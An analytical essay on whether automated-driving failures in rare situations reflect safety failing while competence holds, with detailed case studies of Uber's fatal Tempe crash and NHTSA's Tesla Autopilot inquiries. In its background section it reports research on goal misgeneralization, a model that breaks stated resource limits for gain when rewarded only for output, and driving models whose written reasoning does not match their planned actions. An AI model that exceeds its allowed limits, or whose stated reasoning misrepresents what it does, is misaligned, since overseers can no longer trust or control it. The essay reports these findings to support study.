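# Rare driving situations as evidence on whether safety generalizes less well than competence

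## What rare driving failures could show, and how to tell the explanations apart

An automated driving system (ADS) is the software and sensors that do all of a vehicle's driving within set conditions. The best-known use is in robotaxis, such as those of Alphabet's company Waymo, which carry passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Such vehicles complete routine trips well but still occasionally fail in situations that most drivers rarely meet, such as a flooded lane, a freeway that the police have closed, or a school bus with its stop arms out. In these failures, safe behaviour may have broken down while general driving ability held, or both may have broken down together because the system did not understand the scene.

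### How automated driving works

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, provides the standard vocabulary and sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but a human must supervise and remains responsible. An automated driving system (ADS) belongs to Levels 3 to 5, although at Level 3 a person must still be ready to take over on request. A failure means something different in a driver-assistance system, because the system performs only part of the driving task and its makers count on a person to notice what it misses. When such a car runs into a parked truck, the supervisor has failed too, and the software may never have been designed to respond to the truck.

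Most systems have traditionally split the work into stages. Perception turns camera, radar and laser data into a list of objects and road features. Prediction estimates where the moving objects will go. Planning picks a path and a speed, which the controls carry out. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo paper that introduces a public set of rare driving scenes, describes a shift in research towards end-to-end designs, which map raw sensor data straight to driving actions. After a crash, investigators can use the logs of the older, modular design to check whether perception listed the object, where it was predicted to go and what planning did next. An end-to-end system may not produce these intermediate records.

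Sometimes the system cannot continue normally, for example because a part has failed or the vehicle has left its operational design domain (the roads, weather and hours for which its makers designed the system). Its response is called its fallback, and might be to stop, pull over or ask for help. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to bring the vehicle to a stable stop by itself. SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate functions and notes that being able to perform one does not mean being able to perform the other. A vehicle could therefore drive well but stop in a dangerous place.

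In remote assistance, a human elsewhere advises the vehicle but does not steer it. In SAE International's example, a vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. This help lets a fleet handle more situations, but it also means that a "driverless" car's behaviour in an odd situation depends partly on a person. If that person gives the wrong answer, a car that had correctly stopped can go on to commit a violation.

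### The long tail

The long tail consists of the many driving situations that are each rare but together occur regularly across a large fleet. *Dash2Sim* (2026), a paper on driving simulation, divides them into rare objects (debris, animals), rare layouts (temporary lane closures, washed-out markings), rare behaviour (a car on the wrong side of the road) and rare conditions (snow, glare). Several of these often occur at the same time.

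Xu and colleagues estimated how rare these situations are. They ran an automated filter, made of hand-written rules and a language model that can interpret images, over a set of Waymo driving logs covering 6,391,012 miles. The filter kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of that, which leaves about 0.03% of the driving, or roughly one mile in 3,000. This figure depends on the filter, whose rules use automatic labels for objects and their motion. The filter could therefore miss scenes that the labelling software misread, which are the most important ones to count.

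Collecting more examples of rare driving situations is slow because each additional hour on the road brings mostly common scenes. So an automated driving system (ADS) will always meet situations that were scarce or absent when its makers built it. A difference between the situations a system was built or trained on and those it meets in use is called distribution shift.

### Two hypotheses

In this disagreement, competence means the ability to perceive, predict and control well enough to complete trips. A safety constraint is a limit that must hold whatever the trip requires, such as not hitting anyone or staying stopped for a school bus.

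On the safety-specific hypothesis, safety constraints fail under distribution shift while competence holds. For example, a robotaxi might detect that cones close a freeway ramp and be able to turn away easily, but drive between them because it gives more weight to reaching its destination. On the competence-gap hypothesis, the same robotaxi would enter the ramp because it didn't recognize that the cones closed it. That one mistake would cause it to break a rule and perhaps also get stuck behind a paving machine.

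A failure caused by a competence gap can look identical from the roadside to one caused by safety generalizing less well than competence, but the two call for different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates this with a system that plans using an internal model of how the world responds to its actions. A better model would probably reduce incompetent behaviour in new conditions. But if the part that scores outcomes has a systematic bias, a better model could make things worse, because the system would plan more competently towards the wrong end. Similarly, better scene understanding should make vehicles safer as well as more capable if competence gaps explain the driving failures, but it might not make them safer if the safety-specific hypothesis is right.

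### Where the question comes from

The distinction has a history in AI research outside driving. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent stays capable in a new setting but no longer pursues the intended goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, tightened the definition by requiring that the system be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new setting. The same year, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares forecast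 in *A central AI alignment problem* that capabilities would generalize further than alignment, the match between what a system pursues and what its makers intend. He argued that many different tasks teach the same lessons about effective thinking, while nothing comparable pulls a system's aims towards the intended ones. Others hold the reverse, and *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* sets out their case, though its author ends up mostly pessimistic. Soares's forecast concerns systems far more general than a robotaxi, so a robotaxi's driving, whether careful or reckless, would neither confirm nor refute it.

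Results from experiments on language models have since been mixed. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a small model on computing jobs with stated limits, such as a cap on calls to an outside service. Rewarding only completed work raised verified output under the cap by about a third, but also raised the share of attempts that broke the limit for gain from 12.5% to 70.8%. Adding a penalty for violations reduced that share to zero. The model trained with the penalty also stayed within limits more often on unfamiliar tasks whose approval requirements changed midway. It completed 89.1% of them safely, compared with 53.1% for the model rewarded only for work, though both models finished all the work.

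Other attempts to teach good behaviour have generalized less well. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that training Anthropic's model on dilemmas resembling a test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits, whereas training it to reason through other people's dilemmas did generalize. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model trained on stories about well-behaved AI systems midway through its training. The effect faded as the evaluations became less similar to the stories, while general capability scores stayed about the same. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) likewise found the method's effects inconsistent under less favourable conditions. Safe behaviour seems to generalize well or badly depending on how developers teach it, so the driving case has to be settled with evidence from driving.

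### Why crashes and completed trips do not settle it

Some researchers write safe driving as a constrained optimisation. In the version that Lin, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-aware Causal Representation for Trustworthy Offline Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, use, the aim is to find a policy $\pi$, a rule that turns what the vehicle senses into actions, such that it solves

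$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi,\omega) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi,\omega) \le \kappa$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected total reward over a trip, with terms for forward progress, speed and reaching the goal. The expected total cost, $J_c$, has terms for collisions, leaving the road and speeding, and $\kappa$ is the highest cost the designers will accept. The context, such as the type of road or the density of traffic, is $\omega$, and distribution shift means that $\omega$ in use differs from $\omega$ in training. Both $J_r$ and $J_c$ have to be measured in the new context. Under the safety-specific hypothesis, $J_r$ should stay near its old value while $J_c$ climbs past $\kappa$, whereas under the competence-gap hypothesis both should get worse.

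This test has at least two problems. First, a fixed list of costs can misjudge a rare scene. Xu and colleagues point out that a vehicle may reasonably leave the road partly to avoid an emergency, which the cost function above would score as a fault. The larger problem is that a loss of competence may not show up in both numbers.

Suppose that a hazard occurs once per 1,000 trips. The trip goes safely if the system recognises the hazard, and a dangerous failure follows if it doesn't. In familiar conditions the system recognises 99.9% of hazards, so a million trips bring 1,000 hazards and one dangerous failure. If conditions shift and recognition slips to 99%, the same number of trips brings ten dangerous failures. Dangerous failures have risen tenfold, but trip completion has barely changed. Even if every miss also ended the trip, only nine more trips in a million would fail, a drop in completion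 of 0.0009 percentage points. No part of this system is specific to safety, and the whole change comes from one skill getting slightly worse.

If the hazard turns up on a fraction $p$ of trips and the system recognises it with probability $q$, the rate of dangerous failures is $p(1-q)$. When recognition falls to $q'$, that rate grows by the factor $(1-q')/(1-q)$, which does not depend on $p$. Completion falls by at most $p(q-q')$, so the loss is harder to detect when the hazard is rarer. Comparing only trips that contain the hazard makes it easier to detect. The same drop in recognition could then lower completion by up to 0.9 percentage points, which is small but measurable with enough runs. Paired simulation routes, which repeat the same road with and without a rare event, allow this comparison. They work best as closed-loop tests, in which the system's own actions change what happens next.

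The main confound with collisions is that avoiding them is part of driving skill. SAE International states that for an automated driving system (ADS), crash avoidance "is part of ADS functionality", whereas automatic emergency braking in an ordinary car falls outside the driving-automation levels because it intervenes only for a moment. A robotaxi that hits a pedestrian has both broken a safety constraint and driven badly, so it would be odd to count the crash as evidence that safety failed while competence held.

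Rules that a vehicle can break without crashing separate the hypotheses better. A vehicle can pass a stopped school bus without any lapse in steering, braking or lane keeping. In January 2026, a month after Waymo's recall over such incidents, one of its robotaxis passed a stopped school bus in Austin and no crash followed, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents. A vehicle can also drive smoothly while entering a closed freeway or ignoring a police officer's hand signal. Still, a violation without a crash doesn't show which hypothesis is right, because the vehicle may have given the rule too little weight or may never have detected that the rule applied.

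### Four questions to ask of each failure

Since outcomes alone cannot decide, each incident has to be taken apart. Four questions do most of the work:

1. Did the system recognise the situation?
2. Could it perform the safe action?
3. Did it choose that action?
4. Did the rest of its driving keep working?

A driving failure supports the safety-specific hypothesis only if the system recognised the situation, could have acted safely, did something else, and otherwise drove well. If any of these conditions is not met, a competence gap could explain the failure. If the evidence cannot show whether a condition was met, that question should stay open instead of counting for either side.

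In a **recognition** failure, the system did not detect or correctly classify what mattered. For example, it saw a large yellow vehicle but missed the flashing lights. In a prediction failure, it detected an object but expected it to move differently from how it did. Both are failures of competence, but these can be hard to separate from failures of goals, even in the research that drew the distinction. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent trained with a coin always in the same place might not recognise the coin elsewhere, so "ignores the coin" and "does not see the coin as a coin" may describe the same behaviour. Shah and colleagues provisionally define a system as capable of a task if developers can quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with teaching it from scratch. By that generous standard, a system that misses stop arms but could soon learn to spot them already has the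 capability. A stricter reading seems safer for accident evidence, because without some sign that the system registered the stop arm, there is no reason to conclude that it put another aim ahead of stopping.

**Ability** can fail for physical reasons. A car that identifies a pedestrian half a second before impact has recognised the hazard but cannot stop in time. If the car had enough time, the best evidence of ability is usually how the same system behaves elsewhere. A fleet that stops correctly for most school buses can perform the manoeuvre. If a modest software change fixes the fault, the system probably had the ability already or was close to it. A scope restriction keeps vehicles out of a situation instead of teaching them to handle it, so it doesn't show whether they had the ability, and it can end the incidents without anyone learning what caused them.

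**Choice** is the hardest explanation to establish from outside. A priority failure occurs when the system recognised the hazard or rule but gave another aim priority. Road testing often can't show this, because a disengagement, the switch from automated to manual driving, ends the episode before anyone sees what the system would have done. A record of correct recognition followed by the wrong action is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a system's written reasoning may not match the path it plans. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that write out their reasoning before they act, using rare driving scenes such as road closures, accidents and construction zones. Depending on the model, the written actions and the planned path disagreed in 50 to 97% of scenes. In one example, the model wrote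 that the right side of the lane was closed and that the car would slow down and steer slightly left, but the planned path went straight on at the same speed.

The follow-up tests suggest a poor connection between the models' written reasoning and their path planning. This need not be a priority failure, in which a competing aim overrides what the model knows. When Wagner and colleagues used a simple model of vehicle motion to carry out the written actions, the driving typically improved, so the reasoning was usually a better guide than the planned path. When they scrambled the reasoning into nonsense, the planned paths changed only a little, so the text apparently has little influence on the part of the model that plans the path. The model that planned best acted fully on its own reasoning in only 14% of scenes. These are research models scored on planned paths, not in live traffic, but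 showing a priority failure from any vehicle log would also require evidence of a competing aim, such as a planner that weighs delay against staying put.

**The driving before and after an error** separates a narrow fault from a general breakdown. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. With its view flipped upside down, it got stuck in one spot and did nothing coherent. With a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it crossed the obstacle course as skilfully as ever but followed the partner from one penalty to the next. Only the second result is goal misgeneralization. In traffic, the equivalent signs of intact skill are steady lane keeping, a sensible speed and normal reactions to other road users before and after the error. But smooth driving on its own proves little, because a vehicle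 that has missed a hazard altogether has no reason to slow down and will also drive normally.

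## The Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. According to Business Insider, no autonomous vehicle had killed a pedestrian before. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 SUV to which Uber had added its own radars, cameras, software and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. A test driver, whom Uber called the vehicle operator, sat at the wheel to take over if the system made a mistake. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB's final report on the crash, uses the system's own data to reconstruct how the software had classified Herzberg at each moment.

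### The last six seconds

The SUV was heading north in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. Herzberg was crossing the road from the SUV's left to its right, away from any crosswalk. The street lights were working. Radar first detected her when the SUV was about 350 feet away.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the SUV's path | None |
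| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Static | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer around the object, to its right |
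| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path | Drops the steering plan, detects an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

The SUV hit her at 39 mph. It had slowed by a few miles per hour, but only for a right turn on its planned route.

The sensors tracked the pedestrian until the crash, and the system reported no faults. Its first plan to avoid her, made 1.5 seconds before impact, treated her as stationary. The plan would have steered the SUV to the right, the direction she was walking.

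### Why the software never predicted a crossing

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already located it) and a goal that depended on the object's class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally get the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the history and treated the object as new. With no earlier positions to compare, it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. The investigators do not give Uber's reason for ignoring the history.

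The software reclassified Herzberg so often that it kept resetting her tracking history. It alternated between predicting that she would stay still and, when a label lasted more than a moment, predicting that she would move along the left lane, parallel to the SUV. Both predictions were wrong, and the positions it discarded formed a path across the road.

Classifying the victim as a pedestrian would not have fully solved this. The software gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk, because Uber had not designed it to expect jaywalking. Away from a crosswalk, it could predict a crossing only from a pedestrian's observed speed and direction. That required it to keep classifying the person as a pedestrian, but its classification of the victim kept changing.

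The NTSB's analysis treats the software's limits in classifying pedestrians and in predicting their goals separately. Under the rules it describes, the software used crosswalks to predict where a pedestrian was going, not to classify objects as pedestrians. People sometimes say the software could not recognise a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and one passage of the NTSB's account does read that way.

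Brad Templeton, a commentator on self-driving cars, thinks the prediction failure was worse than the recognition failure. In *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* (2018), he argues that uncertainty about what a distant object is isn't unusual, but that the software should have worked out that this one was moving into the car's lane, whatever it was. That seems right. The recognition failure led to the prediction failure because Uber had made the forecast of an object's path depend so heavily on the object's label.

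The situation was also arguably familiar. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber trained them to expect this. A person pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night is less common, but the software assigned no crossing goal to anyone on foot outside a crosswalk. Uber had left a known situation out of its software, so the crash was not a case of a system meeting something its makers had no reason to foresee.

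### The one-second wait before braking

By the time the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, only hard braking or swerving could have prevented it. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or for a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³ (jerk). When the system detected an emergency, it began what Uber called action suppression. For one second, or until the operator took over, it held back braking while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this period began.

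If braking within those two limits could still prevent the crash, the system braked up to the limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually rather than braking hard to soften the impact. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* had recorded Uber's simpler explanation that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, and many early accounts repeated it.

Uber told investigators that it wanted to limit the effect of false alarms, in which the system detects a hazard that does not exist and makes an extreme manoeuvre. The worry was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. In the 18 months before the crash, other drivers had run into the back of Uber's test vehicles 25 times while the system was driving, but the NTSB does not say how many of these collisions followed unnecessary braking.

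Passenger comfort may also have influenced Uber's decision to turn off emergency manoeuvres. Business Insider reported that in November 2017 Uber's product team asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a planned demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the manoeuvres. They cited safety, saying that sudden moves were risky if the operator did not take over and other drivers were not paying attention. Employees told the outlet that managers also wanted to impress Uber's new chief executive with a smooth ride. The evidence for a trade-off between emergency manoeuvres and false alarms is therefore stronger than the evidence for a trade-off with comfort, though turning off the manoeuvres would have both reduced false alarms and made rides smoother.

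### The backups that were missing

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber set it to switch off whenever the automated system was driving. Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake unit could not rank competing commands. This left the operator as the main protection in an emergency.

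The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. While the SUV was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, where the phone was. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up with about one second left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin reacting in time to prevent the crash.

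Uber had made this lapse more likely. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew from two people to one, and Fortune (2018) reported that it did so despite safety concerns. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the video. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and people who monitor a machine that seldom fails tend to stop watching it closely, an effect known as automation complacency. The fallback in Tempe was a person, whereas later fallback failures, such as when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, involved cars with nobody at the wheel.

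### What the Board concluded and what Uber changed

The Board concluded that the crash was probably caused by the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures to prevent operator complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

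In *Death By Uber 4*, human-factors specialist Marc Green accepts the Board's point that dozens of uneventful trips wear down vigilance, but finds it inexplicable that the Board then named the operator as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. A finding about who should have caught the software's error does not explain why the software made it.

The Board recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, require developers to submit safety self-assessments before public testing, and that NHTSA evaluate them. It asked Arizona to require developers to apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the applications. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same. It also asked Uber to finish setting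 up a formal safety management system. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives closing dates for the recommendations to the association (2020) and Uber (2024), but none for those to NHTSA or Arizona.

Uber resumed public testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It had changed most of the rules that mattered in Tempe:

- The software kept an object's tracking history when its class changed, and could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing between crosswalks.
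- Action suppression was gone, and the system would brake hard even if that could only soften a crash. Uber also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³.
- Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking stayed on. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking command would take priority.
- Two people rode in each vehicle, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one at the wheel looked away for several seconds.

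Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second wait. This is only modestly reassuring about the original trade-off, because the vehicles were now travelling at little more than half their previous speed.

### Would either fault alone have killed her?

Uber's replay of the crash with its September 2018 software helps separate the original software's failure to predict Herzberg's path from Uber's restrictions on braking. In the simulation, the new version identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before impact, which prevented the collision. The test changed several things at once, and Uber ran it on its own product, but a simple calculation supports the result. The SUV was about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, so it could have stopped with steady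 braking of around 2.7 m/s². That is far below the emergency threshold, so even the old restrictions would have allowed it. With a correct prediction, the restrictions would probably not have mattered that night, though they could still have been fatal for someone who stepped out suddenly from behind a parked van.

Volvo tested the opposite case, a late response with full braking, by simulating 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its standard emergency braking switched on. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software detected the emergency. The SUV missed her in 17 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a steady walking pace, and the SUV was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the upper limit the NTSB gives for Volvo's pedestrian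 function. However, in a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

So the pedestrian could probably have survived the late recognition if the car had then braked hard. Removing the one-second wait would not have been enough, because the old jerk limit also added much to the severity of the impact. This limit has received much less attention than the wait. Under it, braking took 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once within the old limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. With the later jerk limit and the same 7 m/s² cap, it would have been a little over 20 mph.

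On this evidence, the crash required the prediction failure, the braking design, and the operator looking away.

### The four questions

For most of the 5.6 seconds before impact, the system did not recognise the situation. It had detected something but had not identified it as a pedestrian or predicted that it would cross the road. In the last 1.2 seconds it still had the wrong label, but it had recognised what mattered, that a person-sized obstacle was in its path and a collision was imminent.

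Early on, the car could have avoided the collision by braking gently, as it did on every trip. By the end, the software's limits on braking ruled out a sufficient response, although the Volvo's brakes could exceed those limits, reaching about 0.92 g on that road.

**Did it choose that action?** Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software had no choice to make because no forecast put Herzberg in the SUV's path. It then placed her partly in its lane and chose to steer around her, based on a wrong forecast that she was standing still. At 1.2 seconds it detected an emergency, but a rule against false alarms took priority over braking. This fits the definition of a priority failure, but people had set that priority in advance for every emergency. The safety-specific hypothesis concerns a constraint that holds in familiar conditions and fails in unfamiliar ones, whereas Uber had suspended emergency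 braking for the first second of any emergency, on any road. Waymo's later school-bus violations are a better place to look for that pattern, because its fleet usually did stop.

The rest of the SUV's driving kept working, in that it held its lane, kept to the speed limit and slowed for its turn, but that proves little because the software had missed the hazard. Uber's vehicles were also not generally competent at the time. According to 12 News, citing a New York Times report, they were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per human intervention in Arizona, while Waymo's test cars in California averaged about 5,600. Companies and roads differ too much for an exact comparison, but a gap that large makes it hard to treat the Tempe crash as a lapse in safety by a system that otherwise drove well. Employees told Business Insider that engineers already knew the software had trouble recognising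 many kinds of objects, including pedestrians, and predicting where they would go.

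## Emergency vehicles: Tesla's driver-assistance crashes and Cruise's collision with a fire engine

The test driver in Tempe was employed to catch the software's mistakes, but Tesla leaves that job to its customers. Its Autopilot is Level 2 driver assistance, which keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic ahead. From 2018 onwards, Teslas using Autopilot or its cruise control ran into a series of police cars, fire engines and road-maintenance trucks that had stopped on highways. In each crash, the car didn't stop and the driver didn't make it stop. Federal investigators later published much more about the drivers than about the software.

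### How the inquiry grew

NHTSA opened the inquiry in August 2021. Its *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists 11 crashes since January 2018, which injured 17 people and killed one. The agency chose crashes in which a Tesla had come upon a scene that emergency crews were attending and hit a vehicle there. Most happened after dark, at scenes with markings such as flashing lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board. In the earliest, a Model S hit a fire engine parked on a freeway in Culver City, California. The lawyer Ashleigh Krick notes that the NTSB found the driver in that crash relied too much on Autopilot.

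In June 2022 NHTSA moved to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically precedes a recall. Its *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 16 crashes. Investigators had added six and dropped one, in Laguna Beach, because the vehicle the Tesla hit was parked out of traffic with no lights on. They also began to examine whether Autopilot made drivers worse at supervising it, so they looked at many crashes that did not involve emergency vehicles.

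Before the agency closed the inquiry in April 2024, its staff reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. They sorted the crashes as follows.

| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver cancelled the steering by accident while cruise control stayed on | 111 | 0 |
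| Car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving, a more ambitious Tesla system | 75 | 1 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully on, or the crash was unrelated | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) bases its findings on the first three groups, which contain 467 crashes. Investigators used onboard video, data recorders and logs for 446 crashes up to August 2022. For the 510 later crashes, they relied mainly on Tesla's own accounts and had video and logs for only some.

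These counts can't be converted into a crash rate because they are incomplete. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla's cars mostly send crash data only when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Some Autopilot crashes became known through other sources, without the car having reported them to Tesla.

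### What the drivers did and what the cars did

The evidence about the drivers is fairly strong. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it would have been visible for at least ten. Only eight hazards appeared less than two seconds before impact. NHTSA also had data on drivers' reactions in 135 incidents. Drivers braked only in the last second or not at all in 82% of these, and steered that late or not at all in 78%.

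Where a stationary obstacle came into view five seconds ahead, the car was physically able to stop, whoever was in control of it. A car travelling at speed $v$ that is $t$ seconds away from a stationary obstacle can stop with a steady deceleration of $v/(2t)$. At 65 mph and five seconds, that is about 2.9 m/s², close to the gentle braking that would have saved Elaine Herzberg in Tempe.

Most of the drivers were not ignoring the car's warnings either. NHTSA had detailed driver data for 11 of the 16 emergency and maintenance crashes. The car's sensors showed that all 11 drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Nine had received no alert about their attention until the last minute before impact, and four of those nine received none at all during the final period of Autopilot use. In other crashes that the staff examined closely,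 37 of the 43 drivers with detailed logs also had their hands on the wheel in the final second. Autopilot was checking for hands on the wheel, and a driver can keep a hand there without looking at the road.

The agency therefore put much of the blame on the design. Autopilot did a great deal of the driving, was easy to switch on and required little engagement from the driver. It also resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering, and then switched its steering off, whereas the other makers' systems that the agency tested let the driver steer and resumed afterwards. This finding concerns driver supervision and would hold however often Autopilot failed to detect a parked fire engine.

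The evidence about the software is thinner, because the agency has not published what Autopilot had detected at each moment, whereas the NTSB did publish this for Uber's software. In most of the 16 crashes the car sounded a collision warning just before impact, and in about half of them its automatic emergency braking came on. So some part of the car usually detected an obstacle, but late. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the first impact. The agency attributes the frontal crashes to situations beyond Autopilot's capabilities, and gives as examples "obstacle detection and/or forward path planning". A failure to detect an obstacle would be a recognition failure, but a failure of path planning might not be.

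A recognition failure still seems to me the most likely explanation, if only because driving into a fire engine serves none of Autopilot's goals.

The main rival explanation is that Tesla, like Uber, accepted more misses to reduce false alarms. Tesla has received many complaints about cars that brake for nothing. NHTSA opened an inquiry in 2022 and counted reports from about 25,900 vehicles, none involving a crash. It closed the inquiry in July 2026 because the hazard to drivers was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). If Tesla's engineers had set Autopilot to ignore doubtful obstacles to avoid such braking, they would have chosen their priorities in advance, as Uber's did. No published evidence shows that they did so for stopped vehicles.

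### A recall aimed at the driver

Tesla recalled just over two million vehicles in December 2023, although Electrek (2024) reports that it did not agree with the agency's findings. The remedy was a software update with five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out:

- larger and higher alerts on the screen of some models
- stricter attention checks just after the driver switches Autopilot on
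- stricter checks near traffic lights and similar controls away from highways
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail the checks
- an optional way of switching Autopilot on with a single pull, after which an accidental steering override also cancels cruise control

Nothing in this list helps the car detect stopped vehicles, so we can't tell from the recall why the software missed them. Tesla had separately sent out updates meant to improve detection of emergency lights in low light, and the agency asked about them in October 2021. Those updates suggest that Tesla saw detection as at least part of the problem, but the agency has not published how well the updates worked.

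On the day NHTSA closed the first inquiry, it opened a second into whether the recall had worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports that twenty cars with the update had crashed in the ways the recall was supposed to address, nine of them head-on into something in their path. When the agency's testers covered the cabin camera, they could find no difference in when the warnings began. The single-pull option was off by default, and a driver could change it while driving. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies automated-vehicle safety, told Fortune (2024) that he struggled to believe much analysis lay behind the remedy. Without the miles driven, the twenty crashes show only that the recall did not end the problem. The second inquiry appears to be still open in December 2026.

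Most of the agency's newer inquiries concern Full Self-Driving (FSD), which also steers through city streets but still needs a supervising driver. One covers crashes in glare, fog and other poor visibility. NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026, after nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and the agency found that the system failed to warn drivers when such conditions blinded its cameras. That would be an especially awkward recognition failure, since a driver can't make up for a blind spot that the car hasn't detected. NHTSA was still requesting data from Tesla in July (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

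Another inquiry concerns cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes while using FSD. According to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), it opened in October 2025 and covers about 2.88 million vehicles. NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* described it as active in April 2026. Running a red light could well be a priority failure, but only if the software had registered the light, which is unknown.

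Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. NHTSA opened an audit of whether Tesla reported crashes on time (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025), and Hill and Parkinson report that redactions in federal records limit what the public can learn (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026). Tesla now also runs robotaxis, which have no supervising driver to share the blame. In October 2026 the agency began considering a petition that rests on three videos (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

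### Were emergency vehicles special?

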